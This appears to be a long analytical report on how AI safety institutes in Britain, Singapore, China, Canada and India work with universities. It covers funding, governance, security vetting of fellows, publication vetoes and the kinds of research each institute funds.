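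The institute still does some civilian work for the government. In January 2026 it began running a year-long fellowship scheme, with $1 million from Meta, in which AI specialists build open-source tools for public services. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* gives the example of models that analyse images to help councils decide which transport repairs to do first. Other fellows are building systems for defence and security teams to run offline or on secured networks.

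### How strong each side's case is

The government's complaint that the institute lacked focus is well supported. The 2024 panel criticised its governance, the 2026 panel criticised its strategy and value for money, and the institute had already called for fewer projects in its own strategy. The government provides most of the charity's income, so it can reasonably ask what the public gets in return.

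There is much less evidence that defence was the right thing to focus on. The 2026 UKRI panel recommended a mission close to the one Kyle had asked for nine months earlier, when he ran the department UKRI answers to. The panel may have reached the same view independently, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with, for example, an institute devoted to health. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, made a different argument in July 2025, accusing the Turing of spreading itself too thinly while ignoring defence and national security (UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank*, 2025). The second charge is wrong, or at least exaggerated, because the Turing had earlier set up a Defence Centre for AI Research with Dstl to work on subjects such as war gaming and AI ethics (ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research*).

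The staff were right that the institute was giving up a lot of work, but the closures and the protest by more than 90 employees came before Kyle's letter, so the institute's own strategy and finances must explain much of the loss. The letter made it less likely that new civilian projects would replace the old ones. It is unclear how many staff objected to defence research itself, because their reported complaints mostly concern redundancies, leadership and the threat to funding.

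The most serious accusations, of misused public money and a toxic culture, remain unproven. An independent investigation of an earlier complaint to UKRI found no concerns, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. The Charity Commission's decision not to open a formal investigation is only weak evidence against the accusations, because regulators can decline to investigate for many reasons.

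The staff's objection to how the change was made seems stronger. In May 2025 a minister told the Lords that the institute was independent and was handling its own reforms. By July Kyle, the technology secretary, was writing to its board about what it should study and how much public money it should expect. EPSRC kept its independence from ministers, and the trustees made the formal decision. But Kyle bypassed EPSRC by writing directly to the institute it funded, and every other university institute with a large public grant could see that this had worked.

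The Turing's charity status protected it from direct orders but not from financial pressure. Its trustees would have had more time to bargain if the institute had held enough in reserve to cover a year or two of salaries, or if the grant agreement had specified the mission for its full five years.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government designed the Laboratory for AI Security Research for security work from the start. It brings together university experts, the intelligence agencies and industry to make Britain more resilient to cyberattacks and support economic growth. Sims reported in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research* that it would start with £8.22 million of public money and invite companies to add more. The government partners include the Foreign Office, the science department, GCHQ (the intelligence agency that intercepts communications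 and protects the government's own) and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

The initial funding is about twice what the AI Security Institute awarded in its first round of grants. It is still a small sum to divide among several universities, so the laboratory's eventual size could depend on how much industry contributes.

Much research on AI security can be open. A team that finds a general way to stop attackers from corrupting a model's training data can publish the method for other defenders to use. The same team would have good reason not to disclose an unfixed flaw in a system that a bank or ministry was using. Work for GCHQ could be classified from the start, in which case even the research question might be secret. A company that paid for part of a project might also want to protect its products or data.

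The laboratory's terms for academics seem to be less public than its funding, and the list of partners does not show what they are. A project for the science department could be as open as an ordinary research grant, while another in the same building could require British citizenship and a security clearance. Before accepting a place, a doctoral student should ask which partner is paying, who must approve publication and whether any part of the thesis could become classified, because having to change topic in the second year may mean starting again.

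### GCHQ in Greater Manchester

GCHQ already had a broad arrangement with universities in north-west England. N8 Research Partnership's *The North West Partnership for Security and Trust* lists Lancaster, Manchester Metropolitan, Manchester and Salford as the four members. They work with the agency on research, innovation, training and public engagement. According to the University of Manchester, GCHQ grouped them by location rather than subject, and this let the agency draw on whole universities instead of a single computing department.

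The agency and the Greater Manchester universities have since launched a centre to study how people and AI can work together, aiming to help shape national security and "the future of work" (University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*). The subject suits a mix of computer scientists, who can make an AI system more accurate, and behavioural scientists, who can find out how people use its advice. For example, if a system flags suspicious messages, an analyst who trusts it too much will miss its errors, while one who trusts it too little will waste time redoing its work.

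The University of Manchester's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026), an August advertisement for up to three researchers, is a good guide to the terms for academics. Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan and Salford host the fellowships jointly, with government support. The fellowships cover the same subject as the centre and the work is for national security, but the advertisement doesn't mention GCHQ or the centre, so the centre's own rules may differ.

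Applicants propose their own research. Successful applicants must then revise their proposals with government colleagues to address the government's priorities and suit national security work. Each fellow has one mentor in the university and another in government. This arrangement gives more direct control than the AI Security Institute has over its grant holders, whose proposals Institute staff help improve before the award. It also helps fellows, who know early that someone wants the results.

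Some of the research will be ordinary academic work, which fellows should try to publish in journals, but only with the government sponsor's approval. The advertisement sets no time limit for approval and no grounds for refusal, so it appears to give the sponsor a veto. That is stricter than the American consortium's rule, under which members wait for NIST to publish the collective results but do not need its consent for each finding. Other research may be classified and solely for the British government and its partner organisations.

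### What vetting does to an academic job

The fellows must be eligible for Enhanced Security Clearance, and preferably also for the higher level, Enhanced Developed Vetting. Vetting at the higher level normally involves detailed questions about a person's finances, relationships and past, most of which a university would never ask a lecturer. The people most reluctant to answer may have nothing to hide from an employer but still not want the state to know much about their private lives.

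British nationals who live in the UK will normally be eligible. The advertisement does not rule out others, but it tells all applicants to consider their eligibility carefully before applying, and many foreign researchers in British AI departments would probably not try. The government has sound reasons to be careful about who sees intelligence material, but the restriction means that three universities will fill an academic post from a fraction of the people who could do the research, in a field where good candidates are already scarce.

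The clearance requirement also makes the job less secure, because the employer can dismiss a fellow who loses clearance even if her research is going well. An academic usually knows what she must do to keep her post, but a clearance decision may depend on information she cannot see or respond to. Nothing in the advertisement suggests that criticising the government would put a fellow's clearance at risk, but a cautious fellow might avoid it anyway because she would gain little by taking the chance.

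Fellows are also subject to the Official Secrets Act and, according to the advertisement, may face restrictions on travel to certain countries. These could prevent a fellow from attending a conference or, more seriously, visiting a parent. The duty to protect secrets continues after the fellowship ends, so a researcher who moves to another university cannot explain the classified part of her work to new colleagues or describe it in any detail on her CV.

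The fellowships run until March 2028, with a possible extension. Applications closed on 31 August 2026, so without an extension a fellow would have at most 19 months. If her vetting took six months, she could spend nearly a third of the fellowship waiting for access to the secret work. She could do open research in the meantime, but would need the sponsor's permission to publish it. The salary is £37,694 to £46,049, while the AI Security Institute pays up to £145,000 below senior level. A young researcher would therefore accept government restrictions on a university salary, and might finish with few publications to show the next employer.

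Some people will still find the fellowship worthwhile. A psychologist who studies how experts make decisions would otherwise rarely get to work with real intelligence analysts, and the fellowship could lead to a permanent government job. Applicants can also decide for themselves, because the terms are stated openly in the advertisement, whereas the Turing's staff had no such choice when the government turned their institute towards defence.

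The fellowships affect students less directly, since applicants must have at least submitted a doctoral thesis. The main risk is to supervision. A fellow with a classified project cannot discuss it with a doctoral student who has no clearance, and a student cannot base an ordinary thesis on secret results, because examiners and later readers must be able to see the evidence. Over time, students with clearance may get the most interesting problems and the best contacts, leaving foreign students in the same department with the rest. A department can limit this by keeping secret work in a separate unit and making sure every student's project is open.

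Defence money also pays for students directly. Dstl and EPSRC jointly fund doctoral training centres and awards to provide a "future pipeline" of qualified staff for defence. This funding helps students who want such a career and universities that are short of money for doctorates. But a department that depends on it will train more people in the subjects the military needs, and probably fewer in others.

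Most British universities seem willing to do more security work, or at least to apply for it. About 100 applied to join the Defence Universities Alliance, a new partnership with the defence ministry, and about 35 were accepted, according to Professional Security's *Defence Universities Alliance*. Oxford's vice-chancellor, Irene Tracey, said that the university would bring its "commitment to academic freedom" to the work. How much that protects an individual researcher will depend on her contract. If it requires a sponsor's approval for every paper, as the Manchester fellowships do, the sponsor could still block publication despite the university's general promise.

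## Singapore and China: universities that act as the national institute

Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes inside government departments and then looked for university partners. Singapore named a research centre that Nanyang Technological University (NTU) already ran as its institute. China's counterpart is a network of eight existing organisations, with its office address at Tsinghua University in Beijing. As a result, neither country had to build a new agency, and academics do much of the institute's work. They appear to have no legal power over AI companies, and their own government is their main source of money.

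### How a privacy centre became Singapore's institute

NTU's Digital Trust Centre began as a national centre for "trust technologies", which included ways to protect privacy, share data safely and prove identity online (Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up 50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*). Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced in June 2022 that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had appointed the university to set it up. On 22 May 2024 IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute (NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024)).

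The centre's funding also began nearly 20 months before its designation as the institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* gives the sum as S$50 million, about US$39 million, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, starting in October 2022. The grant predates the institute and covers all the centre's work, so it is not the institute's budget. Even if the centre had spent the whole grant on AI safety, the total would be less than half of what Britain's institute has for a single year.

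### IMDA's part and NTU's part

IMDA is a statutory board, a public body with its own management that carries out government policy. It is the institute's lead agency, develops the basic policy and represents the institute in dealings with other governments. It also works with the centre on the technical research. An older version of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's home page listed developing policy and forming international partnerships as tasks of the institute itself. The current division of tasks may be a real change or only a clearer description, but it suits a university better because it leaves policy to officials.

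The academics are less independent than this division might suggest. IMDA chose NTU to host the centre, partly funds it, gave it its title and sets the policy that the centre's research supports. The National Research Foundation, a second funder, is also part of the government.

Public descriptions of the institute don't make clear who employs its staff. The centre's contact address is at NTU, and a university normally employs the researchers in a centre it hosts. Their employer matters if they publish something unwelcome, because university employees can appeal to the university's rules on academic freedom, while officials usually can't.

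There is also no clear public account of how results reach ministers. On its *About us* page, the Digital Trust Centre promises "science-based input" to Singapore's work on AI governance. IMDA takes part in the technical work, so its officials probably learn the results during testing, without having to wait for a formal report. This is quick, but outsiders cannot tell whether IMDA has ever rejected the centre's advice.

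The centre also draws on researchers elsewhere in Singapore. It lists six projects as relevant to the institute: three at NTU, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. Some fit their assigned categories only loosely. For example, the centre classes an A*STAR project on testing AI for prejudice as red-teaming, and an NTU project on checking computations as improving language models. It seems to have matched existing research to the institute's needs. This gave the institute work to show from the start, though it might have commissioned different projects if it had been free to choose.

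### Testing models with other institutes

The institute's later work is more focused, concentrating on languages and cultures outside the English-speaking world, on AI agents, and on social effects such as emotional dependency on chatbots. It does much of the testing with other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Singapore used Moonshot, its open-source evaluation tool, in the network's joint test of how agents perform in several languages. An agent has more chances than a chatbot to go wrong in an unfamiliar language. If someone asks it in Malay to cancel one of two hotel bookings, it must understand the request, find the right booking and use the hotel's system correctly. If it misunderstands the request, it could cancel the wrong booking and still report the result in perfect Malay. It makes sense for institutes to share this kind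 of test because each has staff who speak languages that the others do not.

Three further tests, each with one other country, dealt with narrower problems:

- With Japan, the institute translated local safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A literal translation can spoil a question. If the original uses slang for an illegal drug and the translation uses an ordinary word, a model may answer because the question no longer looks dangerous.
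- With Canada, it checked whether language models are consistent judges. Testers often use one model to mark another's answers, because people cannot read them all. If the judge is stricter in French than in English, the tested model will look less safe in French when it may be equally safe in both.
- With South Korea, it studied whether agents leak data during routine tasks. A user might ask an agent to send a colleague the minutes of a meeting, and the agent might attach a file that also contains everyone's salary. Nobody has to attack the system for this to happen.

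The first two partly test the testing methods themselves, since a government that compares models across languages needs to know whether its measurements are reliable. The institute's summary of these exercises gives no scores, so it is more useful for learning what the institute thinks needs testing than for judging how safe any model is.

The subjects also suit a university. A professor can recruit native speakers on campus, publish the translated questions and let laboratories abroad repeat the test, usually without needing security clearances. Singapore has four official languages, so its government has reason to care about the results. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that the institute also develops tests for cybersecurity threats and fraud, and that in October 2026 a United Nations envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called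 the institute a model for other countries.

### The government's own deals with AI companies

By late 2026 the government was making its own safety agreements alongside the NTU centre's work. In June IMDA announced a partnership with Microsoft on the safety of frontier AI (CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026)). The next month, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), a press release from the American non-profit FAR.AI, quoted an IMDA official on the two organisations' joint assessments of how chatbots persuade people and how this might affect vulnerable users. A university could easily have done that research, as the British persuasion experiments show.

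In October Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, promising technical exchanges to evaluate its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* quotes co-founder Ben Mann on the importance of working with safety institutes in Singapore, so the NTU centre may well do some of the testing. But the agreement is with the ministry, so if the centre depends on that agreement for access to unreleased models, the ministry can decide which ones the academics see.

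The government also has money at stake. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is one of Anthropic's main backers and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry and research, under a memorandum with the same ministry (IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026)). That is six times the grant that founded the Digital Trust Centre. There is no public sign that either company has received lenient treatment. Still, the state funds the institute and could lose money if the institute found a serious fault in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

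NTU provides a little distance from these interests, but it is close to the government in other ways. In July 2026 its provost, Christian Wolfrum, was named head of the national AI programme (CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026)). Such appointments are normal in a small country with few senior AI researchers, but they make it more awkward for the university's staff to criticise national AI policy.

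Singapore presents safety and business as parts of the same plan. The centre's aims include strengthening the country's position as a "trusted hub in the digital economy" and helping companies and academics to develop products together. On this view, customers will use AI more if someone competent has tested it, so honest tests are good for trade. This argument holds when the results are reassuring or the faults are easy to fix, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about a popular product with a fault that nobody can fix.

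The government has also begun to look beyond voluntary testing. In September 2026 Teo raised the idea of regulating AI for safety (AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026), and Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. If Singapore passes an AI safety law, NTU could supply the tests, but IMDA would be a more natural choice than a university to fine companies or order them to withdraw models. The institute might then become IMDA's laboratory.

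### How Chinese academics got an institute

Chinese academics campaigned for an AI safety institute for over a year, and some had been warning about AI for much longer. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstructed the campaign in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents.

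Three people at Tsinghua were especially important because between them they could explain the technical risk, write a policy and get officials to listen. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, a professor of public policy, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and in 2021 chaired a committee whose ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a centre for international security.

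Events abroad gave Chinese academics an opportunity in 2023, when Chinese scientists signed international statements on the danger of AI and, in November, China signed the Bletchley declaration. The new British and American institutes then gave the academics a model to copy. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify which risks it meant.

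Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and some set up websites claiming the role. China was not among the ten founding members of the international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no institute. China's absence probably helped the academics, who could argue that without an institute the country would be left out when others discussed how to test models.

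The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared online in early February 2025. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue leads, organised its first event, held on 11 February during the AI summit in Paris (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025)).

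The association still has the eight members it had at its launch. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research organisations: the Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Another member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is an influential state think tank. The last, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is part of the industry ministry and also does work for the military industry. It had played little part in international discussions of AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services or to speak for industry.

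By including so many organisations, the government avoided choosing a winner. But the design did not satisfy everyone. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, one of the local contenders, is not a member, although its director, Zeng Yi, was listed as an expert on the association's website.

### The Chinese and English versions of the founding document

At the Paris event, the association distributed six proposals on international cooperation, in English and Chinese. In both versions, it puts the United Nations at the centre of discussions about AI risk, gives the national institutes a supporting role, and calls for a global ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. This last position was stronger than many governments had taken by then.

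The English and Chinese versions differ in places. In the English version, the association asks for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human survival, meaning fixed levels of capability or risk at which somebody has to act. In the Chinese version, it asks only for early warning about such systems, a milder demand that leaves governments free to decide case by case. Quoting only the English text could therefore make the association's policy seem firmer than the one it presents to Chinese readers.

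Another difference is that the Chinese text names research institutes and universities among the bodies that should work together on AI safety, alongside companies, international organisations and private citizens. The English list leaves out the research institutes and universities. This is probably an accident of translation, though it is odd because the body has its office at a university.

The association's English name also puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The Chinese name describes a research network, which is closer to what the association is. Singer and colleagues think the different orders may be an attempt to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. That seems likely, although the Chinese order also follows the government's usual formula. In April 2026, Liang Zheng, who directs a research centre at Tsinghua,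 expressed the official view that China had always given equal weight to development and security (Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*).

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It can cover the risk that people lose control of AI, the theft of data, or a chatbot that criticises the Party. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess their models for *anquan*, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Some of the association's members test for this kind of output as well as for advice on making dangerous chemicals. A foreign laboratory would need to see the test questions before comparing a Chinese safety score with a British one.

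### What the association does abroad and at home

The association's main work is meeting foreigners. In July 2026 it held a closed-door evening discussion at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people came, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Yao identified three kinds of risk, namely misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". He also described his team's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models. Other speakers discussed safety benchmarks and a scale for rating how well organisations manage AI safety.

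Meetings like this let scientists compare methods and get to know each other, which may be useful in an emergency. Because the meetings are closed, outsiders can't easily judge how much more they achieve. The host's account describes the subjects and speakers but mentions no agreement or plan for a joint test.

The association does much less at home. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The association issued a slightly expanded version in July 2025, but DeepSeek, the best-known original signatory, was not among its signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge had kept it by late 2025, although companies elsewhere also had a mixed record.

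Members of the association do the testing under their own names. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory published a plan for managing frontier risks, along with its test results for Chinese and foreign models. It ran the tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and so drew on the British institute's ideas without any agreement between the two governments. The laboratory would probably have done this work without the association, which had no research team of its own.

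### What remains unclear about its authority

The association claims to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes, but the source of its authority is unclear. Fu wrote at the launch that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, which directs economic planning, has since confirmed this publicly. Neither named a ministry that supervises the association or can overrule it. In late 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English, which suggests that it had no real duties within China.

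The Chinese government can create a formal organisation when it wants one. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai with 29 founding member countries and a signing ceremony attended by the UN secretary-general (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Two days later the association hosted its evening discussion at the same conference. Foreign governments can deal with China through the new organisation, but foreign scientists will probably still find the association more useful.

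The association's vague status may be deliberate. Beijing can adopt a suggestion that Yao or Xue makes to a foreign institute if it looks promising, or treat it as a professor's opinion if it causes trouble. But foreign officials can't be sure that anything they agree with the association will bind a Chinese company or ministry.

The academics' influence on policy is also uncertain. In April 2025 the Party's leaders held a study session on AI, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the leaders may have listened to the group. The timing is consistent with this, but the leaders have many advisers, and DeepSeek's success that January had given them a separate reason to think about powerful Chinese models.

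### Is a university a good host?

The clearest advantage of using universities as the national institute is speed. Singapore's centre had been running for well over a year when IMDA named it the national institute, so it did not need to find a building, write contracts or hire a first team. China's association took longer to form, but most of the delay seems to have been political, and its members had already begun testing models. A country with few AI specialists may have no real alternative to relying on universities, because the people who could staff a new agency already work there.

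Universities are also good at keeping contacts open when governments are on bad terms. Singapore has worked on red-teaming with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's members. In June 2026 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, another Tsinghua professor, joined foreign scientists including Stuart Russell of Berkeley in signing a declaration in London, after discussions on preventing AI-enabled attacks (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*). Chinese and American officials would probably not have agreed on such a text so easily.

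But governments can close these channels. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which restricts the technology that American organisations may supply to it. An American university's lawyers might advise a professor to avoid contact with the academy, even though the listing does not forbid scientific conversation. A year later, several Chinese scientific societies boycotted a leading AI conference because its organisers had used an American sanctions list to bar some Chinese scholars from submitting papers.

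The lack of legal power may matter less than it seems, since the British and American institutes cannot compel companies either. But a government could give new legal powers to a ministry's own office more quickly than to a university, because it can expect civil servants to use them. Most academics would not want to become inspectors, and a company could reasonably object if the professor who inspected its model also advised or had founded a competitor.

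Dependence on one sponsor is a more serious weakness. IMDA gave NTU the title of national institute and could just as easily give it to another body. The members of China's association have more than one source of funds, but nearly all answer to the state in some way. Tsinghua's leaders, like those of most Chinese universities, are generally Party officials, and the university's research priorities tend to follow national ones.

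This affects what academics can criticise. Chinese scientists can speak bluntly about the technology. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that without action humans were "going to be eliminated" by AI, and the leadership has used strong language about it too. Public criticism of the government's handling of AI is much riskier, and the association has not published any. Fu argued openly with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio about whether it is safe to release powerful models for anyone to download, but she defended open release, which is also the strategy of China's leading AI companies.

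Singapore's researchers work under milder constraints than China's, but they too have little to gain from embarrassing the agency that funds them. A host university could protect them by publishing the terms of its agreement with the government, including who employs the staff and whether anyone can delay a paper. NTU could do this without a new law, and readers of its test results could then judge how independent it is.

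## Canada and India: national institutes that fund university projects

Canada and India run their AI safety institutes within government but fund much of the research through individual university projects. An outside research organisation chooses the projects in Canada, while the technology ministry's own AI agency invites proposals in India. This lets both countries involve many researchers without first building a large laboratory. But 20 separate studies may be of little help to a minister who has to decide what to do about a particular model.

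### How Canada divides the money

The Canadian institute opened in November 2024 with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is C$10 million a year, rather less than the American center's starting budget and far less than the British institute's.

Canada's AI safety institute belongs to the department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development, where a dedicated office handles policy and relations with other countries. *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), the department's briefing for the minister, describes two streams of research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds academics to study questions they have proposed, while the National Research Council, a federal agency, works on subjects the government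 has chosen. The Council had started 13 projects by December 2025, including work on detecting deepfakes, making robots safe and assessing the risks of AI agents.

CIFAR received C$27 million, just over half the institute's original budget (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The other C$23 million presumably covers the Council's projects, the office and the institute's other work.

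CIFAR is a charity and an arm's-length funder, and describes the safety programme as independent. It already knew most of the leading researchers because it helps run the national AI strategy Canada adopted in 2017. Under that strategy, more than 120 academics have become Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and the country has set up three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Many of the institutes' researchers are also university professors.

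The government still has influence over the programme because the department pays for it and a government advisory group advises on the safety institute's research priorities. CIFAR's independence therefore protects the choice between proposals better than it protects the programme's size or general direction.

### What CIFAR has funded

By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 20 projects in three rounds:

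| Announced | Projects | Money | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Grants | C$100,000 each for one year | Misinformation, trustworthy language models, safety in laboratories and software |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | C$700,000 each over two years | AI-generated material in courts; bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin |
| March 2026 | 8 Catalyst Projects | More than C$1 million in total | Political persuasion, Indigenous governance, certification, false empathy in chatbots |

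These awards total a little over C$3.4 million, about an eighth of CIFAR's C$27 million, and another Canadian funder shared the cost of the Pidgin project. CIFAR has also handled Canada's C$1 million contribution to Britain's Alignment Project. Sixteen months after the institute opened, most of the programme's money had not yet gone to any announced project. A cautious start gives new researchers time to enter the field, but the models they study will have changed by the time later grants are made.

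Each of the first Catalyst Grants can support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A team that hired two could pay each at most C$50,000, which would leave nothing for computing or experiments. CIFAR also wants the grants to build a community of young AI safety researchers, and the grants may work better for training than for answering large questions.

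Some of the questions are narrow enough for a small grant. Alán Aspuru-Guzik at the University of Toronto is designing safeguards for "self-driving" chemistry laboratories, which carry out experiments with little human help. His design, which borrows from aviation, would include a device like an aircraft's black box, several AI systems to oversee the work, and a computer model of the laboratory to help monitor conditions. If the design works, other laboratories could use it as a safety benchmark.

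CIFAR gave the 2026 grants to projects that draw on the social sciences and humanities (Davidson 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). In one, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of Toronto will survey a representative sample of voters several times to see whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive as people get used to it. This would fill a gap left by studies of single conversations. A voter who talks to the same chatbot every day may come to trust it or learn to recognise its persuasive techniques.

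All ten 2025 Catalyst Grants went to teams with at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Either the rules favoured people CIFAR already supported or those people wrote the best proposals. The 2026 round was more open, and CIFAR lists a chair on only two of the eight teams. The new grant holders include economists, psychologists and a member of the Secwepemc Nation, who is working with academics on a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI.

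CIFAR's announcements don't include the number of applicants or the names of the assessors, so outsiders can't tell how strong the competition was. The programme's co-directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, belong to Mila and the Vector Institute, whose researchers were on eight of the first ten teams. Like Britain's institute, CIFAR could settle most doubts by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

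### Which risks the programme leaves out

At the institute's launch, Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* questioned whether it would concentrate on the most serious risks of the next generation of AI systems. Three months later, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the co-directors would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that an AI much more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. CIFAR's aims for the programme nevertheless cover both short-term and long-term risks of frontier systems.

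The projects partly support the doubts. Several deal with AI agents or with making models do what people intend, but none of the 20 is mainly about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Britain's institute spends much of its effort on those questions. Canada may reasonably prefer to study subjects that its ally does not, but it then has to rely on Britain to share its findings.

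### Fake evidence in Canadian courts

CIFAR gives its largest individual grants to the Solution Networks, teams that build something people outside universities can use. One of the first two networks, Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content, addresses a problem that requires both lawyers and computer scientists.

People can use AI to fake a photograph or video and submit it as evidence. They also use chatbots to write court documents, which may contain invented facts or cite cases that never existed. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, one of the network's co-directors, as saying that people can now do this "at scale and at convenience". Forgery used to take a lot of time and money. An expert can examine a suspicious video, but many people in court cannot afford to hire one.

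The network has six members at universities in Ontario and British Columbia. Bagheri's co-director, Maura Grossman, works at the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School. Karen Eltis is a law professor at Ottawa, and Vered Shwartz and Yuntian Deng are computer scientists who specialise in language. The members plan to develop a free, open-source framework that anyone in the court system, including court officers and people who represent themselves, can use to identify material that may be fake. Grossman wants the tool to be transparent and to identify when its results are uncertain.

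That last requirement matters because even a fairly accurate detector could wrongly flag videos from many honest people. Suppose litigants submit 1,000 videos, of which 40 are fake. A detector that caught 70% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine videos would flag 28 fakes and 48 genuine ones. A judge who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about 48 of the 76 flagged videos. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever most of the evidence is real.

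Computer scientists can reduce both kinds of error, but they cannot decide what a court should do with an uncertain result. The court might ask for the original file and the phone that recorded it, appoint an expert, or let the other side question the witness. Lawyers know which of these a judge can order, and which would be unfair to someone with no money.

The team expects the tool to be useful even if it gets only 50% to 70% of the way to ruling out synthetic content. This is sensible if courts use it to decide what to examine more closely. But it would be dangerous for a busy court to rely on the tool alone to decide whether a video is real, because someone's freedom may depend on the answer, as Grossman points out.

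Making the tool open source would let a defence lawyer inspect how it works and challenge its result, which she could not easily do with a company's secret product. But it would also let a forger run a video through the tool and keep altering it until it passed. The network would have to keep updating the detector, and its two years of funding end in late 2027. The funding is also modest, since C$700,000 divided equally gives each of the six academics about C$58,000 a year.

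If the tool works, officials at the safety institute should readily see its value. The National Research Council does its own research on deepfake detection, and Canada and Australia jointly lead the international network's work on the risks of AI-generated content. Getting courts to use the tool may be harder, because the provinces run most of them and the federal government cannot simply tell them to adopt it.

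### India's hub and spokes

India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme the government launched in March 2024 to strengthen the country's position in AI and spread the benefits. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, wants the institute to develop approaches to safety relevant to the developing world. The government's Press Information Bureau describes IndiaAI as a division of the Digital India Corporation, which belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

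The institute uses what the government calls a hub-and-spoke model. The hub is inside the IndiaAI Mission, and universities, other research organisations and companies join it and take on projects (Government of India). This lets the government use expertise from across the country without moving it all to Delhi. However, someone at the hub has to know enough about each subject to commission good work and recognise when a project has failed.

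The projects began before the institute did. Officials had chosen eight from a first call by December 2024, when the government was still consulting on what form an institute should take. A parliamentary answer from that month, in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house, lists their themes:

- machine unlearning, which means making a model forget part of what it learned;
- generating synthetic data, which can stand in for real records in training and tests;
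- reducing bias in AI systems;
- ethical frameworks for AI;
- tools that protect privacy;
- explainable AI, which gives people reasons for its outputs;
- testing for AI governance;
- tools for auditing algorithms.

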